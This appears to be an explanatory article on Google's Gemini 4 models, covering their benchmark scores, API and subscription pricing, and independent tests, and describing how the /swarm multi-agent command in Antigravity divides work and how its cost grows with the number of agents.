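Google says Neon can direct several Hydrogen agents at once in Antigravity. If it did so here, the 39.0% result came from two models working together. Google DeepMind's table doesn't show whether it did, how long the runs took or what they cost. On the benchmark's first leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra fixed 9.5% of the bugs at an average of $32.50 per project. Knowing Neon's cost per project would help show whether Antigravity searches more cleverly or just does more work. More work alone may not be enough, since 杨 reports that extra computing brought diminishing returns and later edits sometimes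 broke earlier fixes.

Other evidence suggests that a harness usually matters much less than this. SWE-sweep found no clear advantage over Mini-SWE for Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. Scale Labs' *SWE ATLAS* leaderboard, which tests how well agents answer questions about code, also shows small differences. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in Mini-SWE, and Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 in Claude Code and 30 in Mini-SWE. Those models are older, and answering questions requires less of a harness than repairing a whole project. But in Google's table, Opus 5.5 nearly triples its score in Anthropic's harness, which is hard to reconcile with SWE-sweep's results. The runs may have differed in more than the harness, for example in how long each agent could work.

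Google at least published both rows. With only the first, most readers would have concluded that Neon is a far better bug finder than Sol. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that companies often release coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools behind them.

A developer who plans to work in Antigravity should give more weight to the first row, while a company that calls Neon from its own software should start with the second. Even the shared harness may favor some models, because a model trained to use particular tools may do worse with only a command line.

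## What do the four models cost to use?

Carbon and Argon cost twice as much now as they did in November. Since 1 December, Google has charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for both. Neon's rates are 25% lower, and Hydrogen's are half of Neon's. The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and estimates of Neon's savings per task compared with Carbon range from 17% to more than half.

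### Google's price list

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* gives these standard prices per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output, including reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon and Argon, until 30 November | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Carbon and Argon, from 1 December | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 |
| Hydrogen | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 |

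Developers knew about the price increase well in advance. Radar Digital's *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon and announces API price increase* (2026) reported it the day after Argon's release. Carbon's discount had no confirmed end date when Google announced the model in October, according to Artificial Analysis, but Keverenge gave one by 11 November. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 1 December that the new rates had taken effect on schedule, and Google's price page shows no extension.

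On Google's cloud platform, customers received the discount as a credit for half of what they spent. The credit didn't apply to the less restricted cybersecurity versions, so vetted defenders paid full price for those from the start.

The rates are the same for short and long prompts, unlike in the previous generation. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) contrasts Argon's single rate with the two price levels of Gemini 3.1 Pro. For prompts over 200,000 tokens, 3.1 Pro costs $4 for input and $18 for output, so Carbon is only slightly more expensive. For shorter prompts, 3.1 Pro costs $2 and $12, so a developer who moves to Carbon pays twice as much for input and two-thirds more for output.

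Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model Hydrogen replaces, costs half as much as Hydrogen until 31 December. Its introductory discount then ends, and its rates rise to $1.50 and $7.50, the same as Hydrogen's.

Google charges 10% more for requests that a customer restricts to a particular region, as a bank might have to do with its clients' data. Priority service costs 80% more than the standard rate.

### Why cached text is cheap and reasoning is expensive

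To write a reply, a model first computes a set of numbers for every token in the prompt. Google can store these numbers and reuse them if the next request starts with the same text. It charges 5% of the normal input price for the repeated text on Gemini 4, compared with 10% on 3.8 Flash.

Reasoning can't benefit in the same way, because it is new text. A model can process many tokens of a prompt at once, but it must write both its reasoning and its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each. A token of reasoning therefore costs Google about as much to produce as a token of the answer, and Google Cloud charges a single output price for "response and reasoning".

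For all four models, an output token costs five times as much as a new input token and 100 times as much as a cached one, so a total token count is a poor guide to spending. Google reported that Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens in the period up to 4 December, but EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) points out that this figure doesn't reveal revenue. At Neon's standard rates, 100 trillion tokens would cost $15 million if they were all cached input and $1.5 billion if they were all output.

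Developers who don't need an immediate reply can send requests in batches at half price. Carbon's batch rates are now the same as its standard rates were in November. Batches would suit a company summarizing 10,000 customer reviews overnight, since no summary depends on another. They would not suit an agent, which needs the result of each step before it can start the next and might have to wait in the queue every time.

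### What one agent task costs

Suppose an agent sends 2 million input tokens while it repairs a program. Of these, 400,000 are new and 1.6 million repeat text that Google has cached from earlier calls. The agent also writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and answers.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon in November | $0.80 | $0.16 | $1.00 | **$1.96** |
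| Carbon in December | $1.60 | $0.32 | $2.00 | **$3.92** |
| Neon | $1.20 | $0.24 | $1.50 | **$2.94** |
| Hydrogen | $0.60 | $0.12 | $0.75 | **$1.47** |

For the same number of tokens, Neon cost 50% more than Carbon when it launched and now costs 25% less. Neon's price hasn't changed, but Carbon's has risen, so a company's comparison of its bills for the two models from late November is out of date.

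Output is less than 5% of the tokens in this example but about half the cost. If 80,000 of the output tokens were reasoning, halving them with a lower thinking level would save 80 cents on Carbon, a fifth of the bill.

Caching saves much more. Without it, the same job would cost $10.00 on Carbon instead of $3.92.

Three other charges could change these totals:

- **Saving text to the cache.** From 12 January 2027, Google Cloud will charge $3.75 per million tokens for this on Neon and $1.875 on Hydrogen, 25% more than their normal input prices. It lists no such charge for Carbon. If the new rate replaces the normal one and applies to all 400,000 new tokens, the job will cost $3.24 on Neon and $1.62 on Hydrogen. Neon's saving over Carbon would shrink from 25% to 17%.
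- **Web searches.** Customers get 5,000 Google searches a month free across all Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, then pay $14 per 1,000. Google counts every search the model makes, and one question can lead to several. Twenty searches would add 28 cents, which is almost a fifth of Hydrogen's bill. Google doesn't charge for the input tokens that the search results add.
- **Failed requests.** Google normally charges nothing for these. Since 13 November, however, it has charged for the retrievable part of any output longer than 32,000 tokens, even if the request later times out. This mostly affects jobs that use the Gemini 4 models' very long outputs.

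### How much does Neon save per task?

The models use different numbers of tokens, so the gap between their costs per task can differ from the gap between their token prices. AiSeek reports that Google claimed at launch that Neon costs 32% less per task than Carbon at its default thinking level. Constantin's headline about the launch puts Neon at "60% of the cost". Artificial Analysis measured $6.44 per task for Neon and $7.76 for Carbon with each model at its top setting, and found that Neon costs less than half as much as Carbon when both run at the high setting.

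All three of Neon's token rates are 75% of Carbon's December rates, so dividing each cost ratio by 0.75 gives a rough estimate of how many tokens Neon used for every token Carbon used.

| Reported figure | Neon's thinking level | Neon's cost relative to Carbon's | Implied token use relative to Carbon's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% lower | high | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 60% of the cost | Not given | 0.60 | 0.80 |
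| Less than half | high | Below 0.50 | Below 0.67 |
| $6.44 against $7.76 | xhigh | 0.83 | 1.11 |

This assumes that Google, like Artificial Analysis, used Carbon's full price. That seems likely, because a 32% saving over the discounted price would mean Neon needed only 45% as many tokens as Carbon.

The thinking level explains most of the disagreement. Neon uses more tokens than Carbon at xhigh and fewer at high. The 60% figure lies between the two estimates for high, so it probably describes that level too. Google's 32% still differs from the saving of more than half that Artificial Analysis found at the same level, most likely because the tasks were different. Artificial Analysis used the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, while AiSeek doesn't say which tasks Google used.

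#### Why xhigh costs so much more

At the high setting, Neon costs less than $3.88 per task, which is half of Carbon's $7.76. At xhigh, Neon costs $6.44 per task, at least 66% more than at high, and scores about one point higher on the Index.

Longer reasoning can't explain all of the extra cost at xhigh. Carbon writes about 123,000 output tokens per task, according to Artificial Analysis, and Neon at xhigh writes about 15% more, or roughly 141,000, which cost $2.12 at Neon's rate. The difference in cost between Neon's two levels is more than $2.56, which exceeds the cost of all its output at xhigh. Neon must therefore also use much more input at xhigh, probably because it takes more steps and resends a longer history at each one.

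A developer who wants to control costs should therefore watch how many steps an agent takes as well as how much it reasons.

#### What buyers paid in November

Whether Neon was cheaper than Carbon at launch depended on the setting and the job. While Carbon was discounted to half price, it cost $3.88 per task on the Index. Neon cost 66% more at xhigh but less at high, although its price per token was 50% higher. Google's 32% figure gives a different result for high, because a model that costs 68% as much as Carbon at full price costs 36% more than Carbon at half price.

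Cost also depends on the size of the job. Copes tried Neon, Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 on two small coding jobs. Neon saved 42% on a search through 100,000 tokens, but used a lot of reasoning on short tasks. The saving was presumably over Opus, since Carbon's input was still cheaper than Neon's at the time.

Reasoning can make up most of the cost of a short request. In a made-up example, Neon writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, which together cost 4.6 cents. If the prompt has 100,000 tokens, the input costs 30 cents and reasoning is a small part of the bill. If the prompt has 500 tokens, the input costs 0.15 cents and reasoning accounts for almost the whole bill. For short requests, it may be worth trying Neon at the low setting or using Hydrogen.

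Developers whose requests Google moves from Argon to Carbon on 15 December may notice little difference in cost. Artificial Analysis measured $7.68 per task for Argon at full price, 1% less than for Carbon.

### What each subscription includes

People who use Gemini through Google's own products pay a monthly fee, or nothing, instead of paying by the token. This table shows the main Gemini 4 models on each plan, with US prices:

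| Plan | Monthly price | Gemini app | AI Mode | Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Hydrogen | Hydrogen | None |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | Hydrogen, Neon | Hydrogen, Carbon | Hydrogen, Neon |
| AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon | Hydrogen, Carbon | Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon |

Carbon in AI Mode was available only to Ultra subscribers at its release on 10 November, but Schwartz reported that Google had extended it to Pro subscribers by 16 November. Google's AI Plus plan doesn't include Neon. Pro and Ultra do, and EconoTimes reports that Ultra has higher limits for it.

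Neon made the biggest difference to Pro subscribers who write software. Radar Digital reported in October that Google was limiting Argon in Antigravity to Ultra subscribers, and Google did the same with Carbon. Neon gave Pro subscribers a model close to Carbon's level in Antigravity, on a plan that costs a fifth as much as the cheapest Ultra plan.

A subscription can be much cheaper than the API for someone who uses it heavily. At API rates, $19.99 would pay for fewer than seven of the repair jobs above on Neon, and $99.99 would pay for about 25 on Carbon. On the $99.99 plan, the developer paddo finished 13 test runs with Carbon in just over two hours before reaching the limit. Those runs may well have been smaller than the repair job, but if they were as large, they would cost about $51 at December's API rates, or half the monthly fee.

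The plans don't include API access, so a company that wants to build Gemini into its own product needs the API separately. Hydrogen has a free API tier, but Google uses what developers send through it to improve its products. Google doesn't do this with paid requests, so a company that handles confidential documents would probably want to pay even for a small trial.

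## What have independent testers found?

Artificial Analysis is the main outside source of figures on Gemini 4. The firm ranked Carbon first on its Intelligence Index in late October and Neon third in November, and it measured very low hallucination rates for Argon and Carbon. Carbon and Neon are also generally among the strongest models on other leaderboards and in a few developers' own tests, but these results give little reason to rank one above the other.

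### How the Intelligence Index works

The Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and the number of tasks. The last column below, calculated from these figures, shows how much a model would have to improve on one test alone to gain one Index point.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Improvement worth one point |
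|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Prepares files for simulated business projects | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real software to a standard its maintainers would accept | 15% | About 9 of 132 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific research tasks on a command line | 15% | About 5 of 70 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does software and system tasks on a command line | 10% | About 7 of 66 tasks |
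| CritPt v2 | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | 4 of 40 problems |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-level academic questions | 10% | 100 of 1,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience: accuracy | Answers factual questions | 10% | 300 of 3,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience: hallucination | Admits when it doesn't know | 5% | A rate 20 percentage points lower |
| AutomationBench-AA | Completes office work across several business apps | 5% | About 131 of 657 tasks |
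| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% | 20 of 100 tasks |

In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that 60% of the Index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. This makes it harder for a model to score well just because a test was in its training data.

The firm runs every model in the same harness on a given test, so the Index compares models more than products. It uses Mini-SWE for both Terminal-Bench tests and its own harness, Stirrup, for FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase. The Index usually reports a model's score at its highest thinking level, which is "max" for Claude Opus 5.5.

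Computer checks grade some of the tests, and AI models grade others. On AA-Briefcase, the graders come from panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit any bias graders have toward their own model family.

Artificial Analysis depends on Google for early access. It published scores for Argon and Carbon on the days Google announced them, when only selected users could try the models. It also worked with Google DeepMind to launch MKA, the test of complicated visual files, though MKA isn't part of the Index. In its launch articles on Argon, Carbon and Neon, the firm doesn't state who paid for the runs.

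### What can a one-point gap mean?

A one-point gap could easily be due to chance. Suppose the 70 science tasks happen to suit one of two equally good models slightly better. If that model solves five more tasks than the other, it gains a point on the Index. A rough calculation from the number of tasks in each test suggests that the choice of tasks alone could move a model's score by one or two points.

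Rounding adds to the uncertainty. Scores of 60 and 61 could stand for 60.4 and 60.6, or for 59.5 and 61.4.

Scores also depend on how answers are graded. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer AI model for some of its grading. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points even though the model itself had not changed.

These explanations can't account for the whole nine-point gap between Argon and Carbon. Published scores on the individual tests account for about four of those points. Carbon gained about 1.8 points from Terminal-Bench-Science, 1.0 from factual accuracy, 0.9 from AA-Briefcase and 0.8 from Terminal-Bench 4.0, and lost about a third of a point because it hallucinated more. Much of the rest probably came from FrontierCode 2.0, where Argon had plenty of room to improve. It scored only 25.7%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial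 Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

### How did Google's rank change?

In early September, Google's best model on the Index was Gemini 3.8 Flash, in tenth place, according to Fortune (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but it had not appeared. Argon came out at the end of September and scored 12 points higher than 3.8 Flash.

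| Date | Model | Index version | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon | 4 | 53 | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 27 October | Argon | 5.0 | 50 | 6th |
| 28 October | Carbon | 5.0 | 59 | 1st |
| 18 November | Neon at xhigh | 5.0.1 | 61 | 3rd |

In October, Argon went from level with GPT-6 Astra to seven points behind it because Artificial Analysis replaced several tests, not because Argon got worse. Two of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, account for about four of those seven points. Astra scored 42% on FrontierCode 2.0.

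Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who keeps a dated record of Index scores, warns that scores from different versions of the Index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. This caution applies to comparing Carbon's 59 with Neon's 61. By the time Neon came out, Carbon's score had risen to 60 and Opus 5.5's from 58 to 59, so Neon was only one point ahead of Carbon.

Carbon led Opus by a single point in October as well, so its first place was weak evidence that it was the better model. Neon's third place, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, is similarly weak evidence that it is better than Carbon or Opus, because Carbon was only one point below it and Opus two.

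### Why does Neon score higher than Carbon?

Neon leads Carbon by one point when run at xhigh, a thinking level Carbon lacks. When both run at high, they score the same but Neon uses far fewer tokens, which is arguably a better result for Neon than the extra point.

The order could be different at lower thinking levels, but Artificial Analysis's launch article on Neon gives no scores for them. Opus 5.5, for example, scored 58 at its highest level and only 35 at low, where it cost about a tenth as much per task. If Carbon lost 15 points at low and Neon lost 25, Carbon would be far ahead there. A developer who plans to use the low level to save money can't tell which model to choose from the scores at the highest level.

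The Index also barely tests the long projects for which Google recommends Carbon. AA-Briefcase comes closest, since it imitates business projects that last several weeks. But the agent does each task in a separate run, and for later tasks it may get standard files in place of its own earlier work, so an early mistake may not affect later tasks the way it could in a real project. FrontierCode stops the agent after 500 turns.

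### How well do the models work as coding agents?

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with a coding tool. In November, Neon did about as well as Anthropic's best models at roughly half the cost.

| Model and tool | Thinking level | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon in Antigravity | xhigh | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | xhigh | 58 | $15.47 |
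| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | max | 58 | $12.61 |
| Carbon in Antigravity | high | 55 | Not given |

At these rates, 100 tasks would cost $686 with Neon, $1,261 with Opus and $1,547 with Fable. Neon's one-point lead means little, but the difference in cost matters to any team that uses agents every day.

Google's most striking claim for Neon is that it fixed almost four times as many bugs as Opus on SWE-sweep, with each model in its own developer's harness. On the Coding Agent Index, which also pairs each model with its own developer's tool, the two are about level. Neon may be unusually good at finding bugs that haven't been described to it, as SWE-sweep requires, but a team shouldn't expect a fourfold advantage in ordinary coding.

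In October, Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 on the Coding Agent Index and Opus 62. The firm wrote that Google had "historically underperformed in this area" and that the improvement stood out. Both scores were four points lower by November, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. The October version included FrontierCode 1.1, which Cognition had just replaced with version 2.0. So Carbon's 59 in October doesn't mean it was as good as Neon in November.

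### How often do the models guess?

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and says it doesn't know the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of all the questions wrongly.

Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, whose 3,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. In late October, the rate was 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon, the two lowest rates among the models the firm had tested. It was 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

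These rates are easier to understand alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis reports that Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon. Opus must have answered about 65% correctly, judging by its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Out of 100 questions, the results would look roughly like this:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers that are wrong |
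|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 1 in 24 |
| Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 1 in 14 |
| Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 1 in 5 |

Opus gives the most correct answers, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Argon is rarely wrong but leaves half the questions unanswered. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz might prefer Opus, since a wrong answer does little harm and is easy to look up. A pharmacist checking the maximum dose of a drug would be much better off with a model that gives no answer rather than a wrong one.

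Carbon has the highest net score of the three at 54, against 48 for Opus and 46 for Argon. It gives ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones, a tradeoff most users would probably accept.

Google reported the opposite from its internal tests, in which Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. Both findings could be right, because AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall, while Google's count of unsupported claims could also include statements that go beyond a document the model has just read.

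Argon's hallucination rate was 15% when Artificial Analysis first tested it in September. The firm then removed the easiest questions, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so the fall to 4% doesn't show that Argon improved. Some of the original "hallucinations" may have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. GPT-6 Astra's rate, however, only fell from 51% to 50%.

The firm's article on Neon gives no hallucination rate for Neon or Hydrogen, and Google's figure for Hydrogen's unsupported claims isn't comparable to the firm's rates. The missing rate matters most for Hydrogen, because it is the default model in AI Mode. Carbon's rate was nearly three times Argon's even though Google reportedly built one on the other, so the newer models may not guess as rarely as Argon.

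### Results on office work

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects. An agent might have to read emails, interview transcripts and spreadsheets, then write a report for a board meeting. Graders check each submission against a list of requirements and compare pairs of submissions to decide which has the better analysis and which looks more professional.

Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, met 65% of the requirements in September, the highest share the firm had recorded, but scored only 1308 Elo for presentation. Carbon scored 1598 in October. Neon reached 1771 at xhigh, 45 points more than the previous leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a standard Elo scale, graders would prefer Neon's presentation to Sonnet's about 56% of the time.

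Neon is further from the top on the test as a whole, with a combined score of 1700 compared with Sonnet's 1812 in late October. Artificial Analysis has revised how it calculates these ratings, so scores from different months may not be exactly comparable. A report from Neon that looks excellent won't necessarily contain better figures than a plainer one, so a manager still has reason to be careful with it.

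Artificial Analysis also ran MKA. Neon scored 56%, Carbon two points less and Claude Fable 5.2 57%.

### The Vals and Arena rankings

Vals AI combines several of its tests in the Vals Index. Neon came second, according to AiSeek, which takes the ranking from Google's launch post. Neon scored higher than both rivals in Google's table, so the model in first place must be one that Google left out. Neon, Carbon and Opus 5.5 scored within a point of one another. Google also reported that Neon led Legal Research Bench and Tax Agent Bench, two tests of professional work.

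Agent Arena ranks the four models in the same order as the Intelligence Index (Neon, Carbon, Hydrogen, Argon), if Hydrogen has kept its rank from launch. This agreement makes it more likely that Argon is the weakest of the four at agent work. Neon ranked second on Agent Arena for steerability, or how well a user can direct an agent.

Argon does much better on Arena's text leaderboard, where people compare single chat answers and may prefer one for its style. It could therefore be pleasant to talk to but a poor choice for a long task with many tools.

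### What have developers found?

In paddo's test, Carbon had only one more clean run out of 20 than Argon, and it wrote more tokens than any other model paddo had tested.

Neon got every answer right in the two small jobs Copes gave it, including rewriting a commit message (the note that describes a change to code). In a later review, Copes called it "a great model" and noted that it ranked second on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions meant to be easy for people with common sense.

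The same review describes harder tests by another developer, known as Theo, who used Neon on real projects in a coding tool called T3 Code. Neon had to find out why a rented server was slow, set up another machine, diagnose a bug in T3 Code itself, and make a program called TS-Rust smaller and faster. These jobs are closer to a developer's normal work than most benchmark tasks are. However, one person chose them, and there are too few to show how often Neon would succeed.

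The clearest complaints about Carbon are about its speed. Kernel and paddo reported long waits, consistent with the times Artificial Analysis measured. Neon's times are shorter, so it should frustrate developers less.

### Do index scores mislead about real work?

A single average can mislead a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work. In October, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, 18 points below Argon. Yet on FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek scored 28% and Argon 25.7%. The difference is only about three tasks, but a team that chose Argon for its higher Index score would have gained nothing on this kind of coding.

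Carbon ranked first but had a similar weakness. It led four of the nine tests, including HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, but not the coding tests or AA-Briefcase. On AA-Briefcase it scored 1609 Elo, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored 1678 there but only 46 on the Index. Kimi might well have been the better choice for a consulting firm that wanted reports written.

The tests also leave out much of what happens at work. On AA-Briefcase, an agent can't ask its manager a question, search the web or correct a draft after feedback. If a manager asked for "last year's sales" and the files had figures for both the calendar year and the financial year, a good employee would ask which one the manager wanted. The agent has to choose one and note the assumption, so the test doesn't measure how well a model asks questions.

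Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the Index "may not apply directly to every use case" but considers it more useful than any other such measure. Raschka uses it as a broad check on new models. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about creating meaningful tests for the best models. If so, a rising score may partly show that Google has become better at preparing for this kind of test.

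A company's own trial avoids most of these problems, but a small trial can't distinguish models with similar success rates. In paddo's test, the nine-point gap between Argon and Carbon shrank to one run in 20. If Argon's true success rate were 80% and Carbon's 85%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 900 runs of each model. Twenty runs are enough to show that a model is too slow, too expensive or often wrong on the company's own code. Those problems may matter more than a one-point difference on the Index when choosing between Carbon and Neon.

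## How does Antigravity's /swarm command run a team of agents?

The `/swarm` command splits one request among several named agents, which work in parallel and exchange messages on a shared board. A verifier checks their work. Google introduced the command as a preview alongside Carbon in November. It should suit large jobs that divide into fairly independent parts, but there is little public evidence that a swarm does better work than one agent.

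### What developers do in Antigravity

Antigravity began in November 2025 as a code editor. *The Pulse* (Gergely, 2026) calls that version "pretty much a clone" of Windsurf, an editor whose team Google had acquired for $2.4 billion. In May 2026 Google made the agent part a separate application. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes three current forms: a desktop app with no code editor, an editor with an agent in a side panel, and a command-line version.

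A developer describes a task, and an agent carries it out. The agent can edit files, run tests, and open the finished page in a browser to try it out. The project stays on the developer's computer, but Antigravity sends the prompts and relevant code to Google's servers, or to Anthropic's if the developer chooses a Claude model.

Copes writes that developers mostly start a task, check on it, and approve what needs approval, rather than watching the agent as it types. To make this easier, agents produce task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which Google calls Artifacts. A developer can comment on a plan much as they would on a shared document, and the agent takes the comment into account without stopping.

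### When did /swarm appear, and who can use it?

Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists `/swarm` under version 2.31.0, dated 9 November, the day before Carbon's general release. TecStudio's *Google libera Gemini 4 Carbon ao público* (2026) described `/swarm` on 10 November as a test of agent teams coordinated by a single command.

It is one of several ways to use more than one agent or model in Antigravity:

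| Feature | Date | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| `/swarm` | 9 November | Very large engineering jobs |
| Orchestrator | 12 November | Everyday features and debugging in one session |
| `/teamwork` | 13 November (earlier preview in May) | Research and engineering, including tasks that last several days |
| `/boost` | 13 November | Everyday programming, as a lighter version of `/teamwork` |

The summary in Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* doesn't specify a subscription plan, model or maximum number of agents. Only Ultra subscribers can select Carbon in Antigravity, so a swarm of Carbon agents presumably requires an Ultra subscription. It is unclear whether AI Pro subscribers can run a swarm with Neon or Hydrogen. Google says Neon can direct several Hydrogen agents in Antigravity, but that may be a separate feature.

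### One run, from prompt to finished code

Suppose a clinic's appointment website is only in English. A developer types `/swarm` and asks for a French version of the whole site, including the emails, with all the existing tests still passing. The division of work, the parallel agents, the message board and the verifier come from Google's summary. The other details below are guesses based on the rest of Antigravity.

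1. Antigravity divides the job among named agents. One might take the web pages, another the emails, and a third the dates and forms. Google's summary doesn't cover whether the developer can change this plan before the work starts.
2. The agents start. An ordinary Antigravity agent can edit files, run commands, search the web and use a browser, so these agents probably can too. The summary leaves open how many agents start and who decides the number.
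3. They work at the same time. In Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator*, the company describes swarm jobs as "multi-worktree". A worktree is a separate working copy of a project, which would let each agent edit files without overwriting another agent's changes.
4. They post messages on the shared board. The agent translating the pages might announce that it has saved the text of the "Cancel" button under the label `cancel_button`. The agent working on the emails can then use that label instead of adding a second translation.
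5. Someone has to combine the separate copies. Two agents may have changed the same file of French text in different ways. Google's summary doesn't specify whether a lead agent, the verifier or the developer resolves this.
6. The verifier checks the work. It might open the booking page and find that 3 April appears as 4 March. What it checks against, and how often it can send work back, are also missing from the summary.
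7. The developer reviews the changes and decides whether to keep them, as at the end of an ordinary session.

The developer may also have to approve individual actions during the run. Version 2.31.0, for example, made the browser agent ask before downloading a file. With a dozen agents working at once, these requests could pile up, and a developer might be tempted to switch them off. In *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (2026), the developer let Antigravity run any terminal command without asking to make the process as fast as possible. The risk is small in an empty test folder but much larger on a clinic's real website. Google's summary doesn't explain how to stop one agent while the others continue.

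### How the bill grows with the number of agents

Every agent has to read enough of the project to do its part, as well as the other agents' messages. Suppose translating the clinic's site costs $12 in tokens on Carbon, however many agents share the work. Suppose each agent first reads 200,000 tokens of code, then posts ten messages of 500 tokens each, which all the others read. Suppose, too, that a quarter of the job can't be split, because the agents must agree on labels first and combine their work at the end.

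At Carbon's December prices, the costs and speeds would be:

| Agents | Translation work | Reading the code | Messages | Total | Speed compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.00 | $0.80 | $0.00 | **$12.80** | 1.0× |
| 4 | $12.00 | $3.20 | $0.64 | **$15.84** | 2.3× |
| 16 | $12.00 | $12.80 | $6.40 | **$31.20** | 3.4× |
| 64 | $12.00 | $51.20 | $87.04 | **$150.24** | 3.8× |

The cost of reading the code rises in proportion to the number of agents, but the cost of messages rises roughly with the square of that number, because every agent has to read every other agent's messages. A team can never be more than four times as fast as one agent, since a quarter of the job takes the same time however many agents there are. Four agents seem a good balance of cost and speed here. Going from 16 to 64 would cost almost five times as much and save very little time.

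A real swarm could cost less if the agents start with identical text that Google has cached. It could also cost more, because the harness may resend old messages at every step and two agents may do the same work.

According to mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), 93 agents in Google's May demonstration made 15,314 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash while building an operating system with `/teamwork-preview`, the early version of `/teamwork`. mcp.directory's *Antigravity 2.0* (2026) puts the bill at $916.92, or about $10 per agent and six cents per call. Google warned subscribers that they would exhaust their "entire weekly quota within a couple of tasks", or even during the first.

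Carbon's quota can also run out quickly. At the rate paddo's four parallel sessions used theirs, a swarm of 16 would reach the limit in about half an hour.

### What users have reported

Google wrote on 12 November that developers had used `/swarm` to launch tens of thousands of swarms in a couple of days. That shows a lot of interest, but not how many swarms finished their jobs or whether users were satisfied.

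Users' accounts of Antigravity's older team features are mixed. The developer who used four subagents gave them one prompt, and in 90 seconds they built a small working app with a back end, a front end and tests. On Google's developer forum, Desmack wrote in *The /teamwork-preview slash command* that the feature looked awesome, but couldn't get it to work and wasn't sure of having the right subscription. Some people with business Ultra accounts couldn't find the command either. Google may have fixed these problems since, and `/swarm` may have different ones.

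### When do several agents beat one?

A team has an obvious advantage when the parts of a job don't depend much on one another, as with the clinic's pages and emails. It helps much less with a bug where each step depends on the result of the last. Google recommends against running several frontier agents on every step of routine work, because this slows developers down and uses up their quota. For routine work, Google offers Orchestrator, which switches between Carbon and Hydrogen as a task becomes harder or easier. A conventional router, by contrast, chooses a model from the first prompt and keeps it for the whole task, even if the task turns out to be harder than it looked.

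Several agents can also try different solutions to the same problem. If one attempt has a 30% chance of success, there is a 76% chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds (1 − 0.7⁴). This only helps if something can reliably pick out the attempt that worked. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, the `/teamwork` command has agents try solutions in parallel, and automatic checkers that Google calls "falsifiers" test which ones work. A falsifier can be a set of tests, a simulator, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a measurement of how fast the code runs. Each agent gets only the files and tools it needs for its part, which is meant to keep it from losing track of a task over several days.

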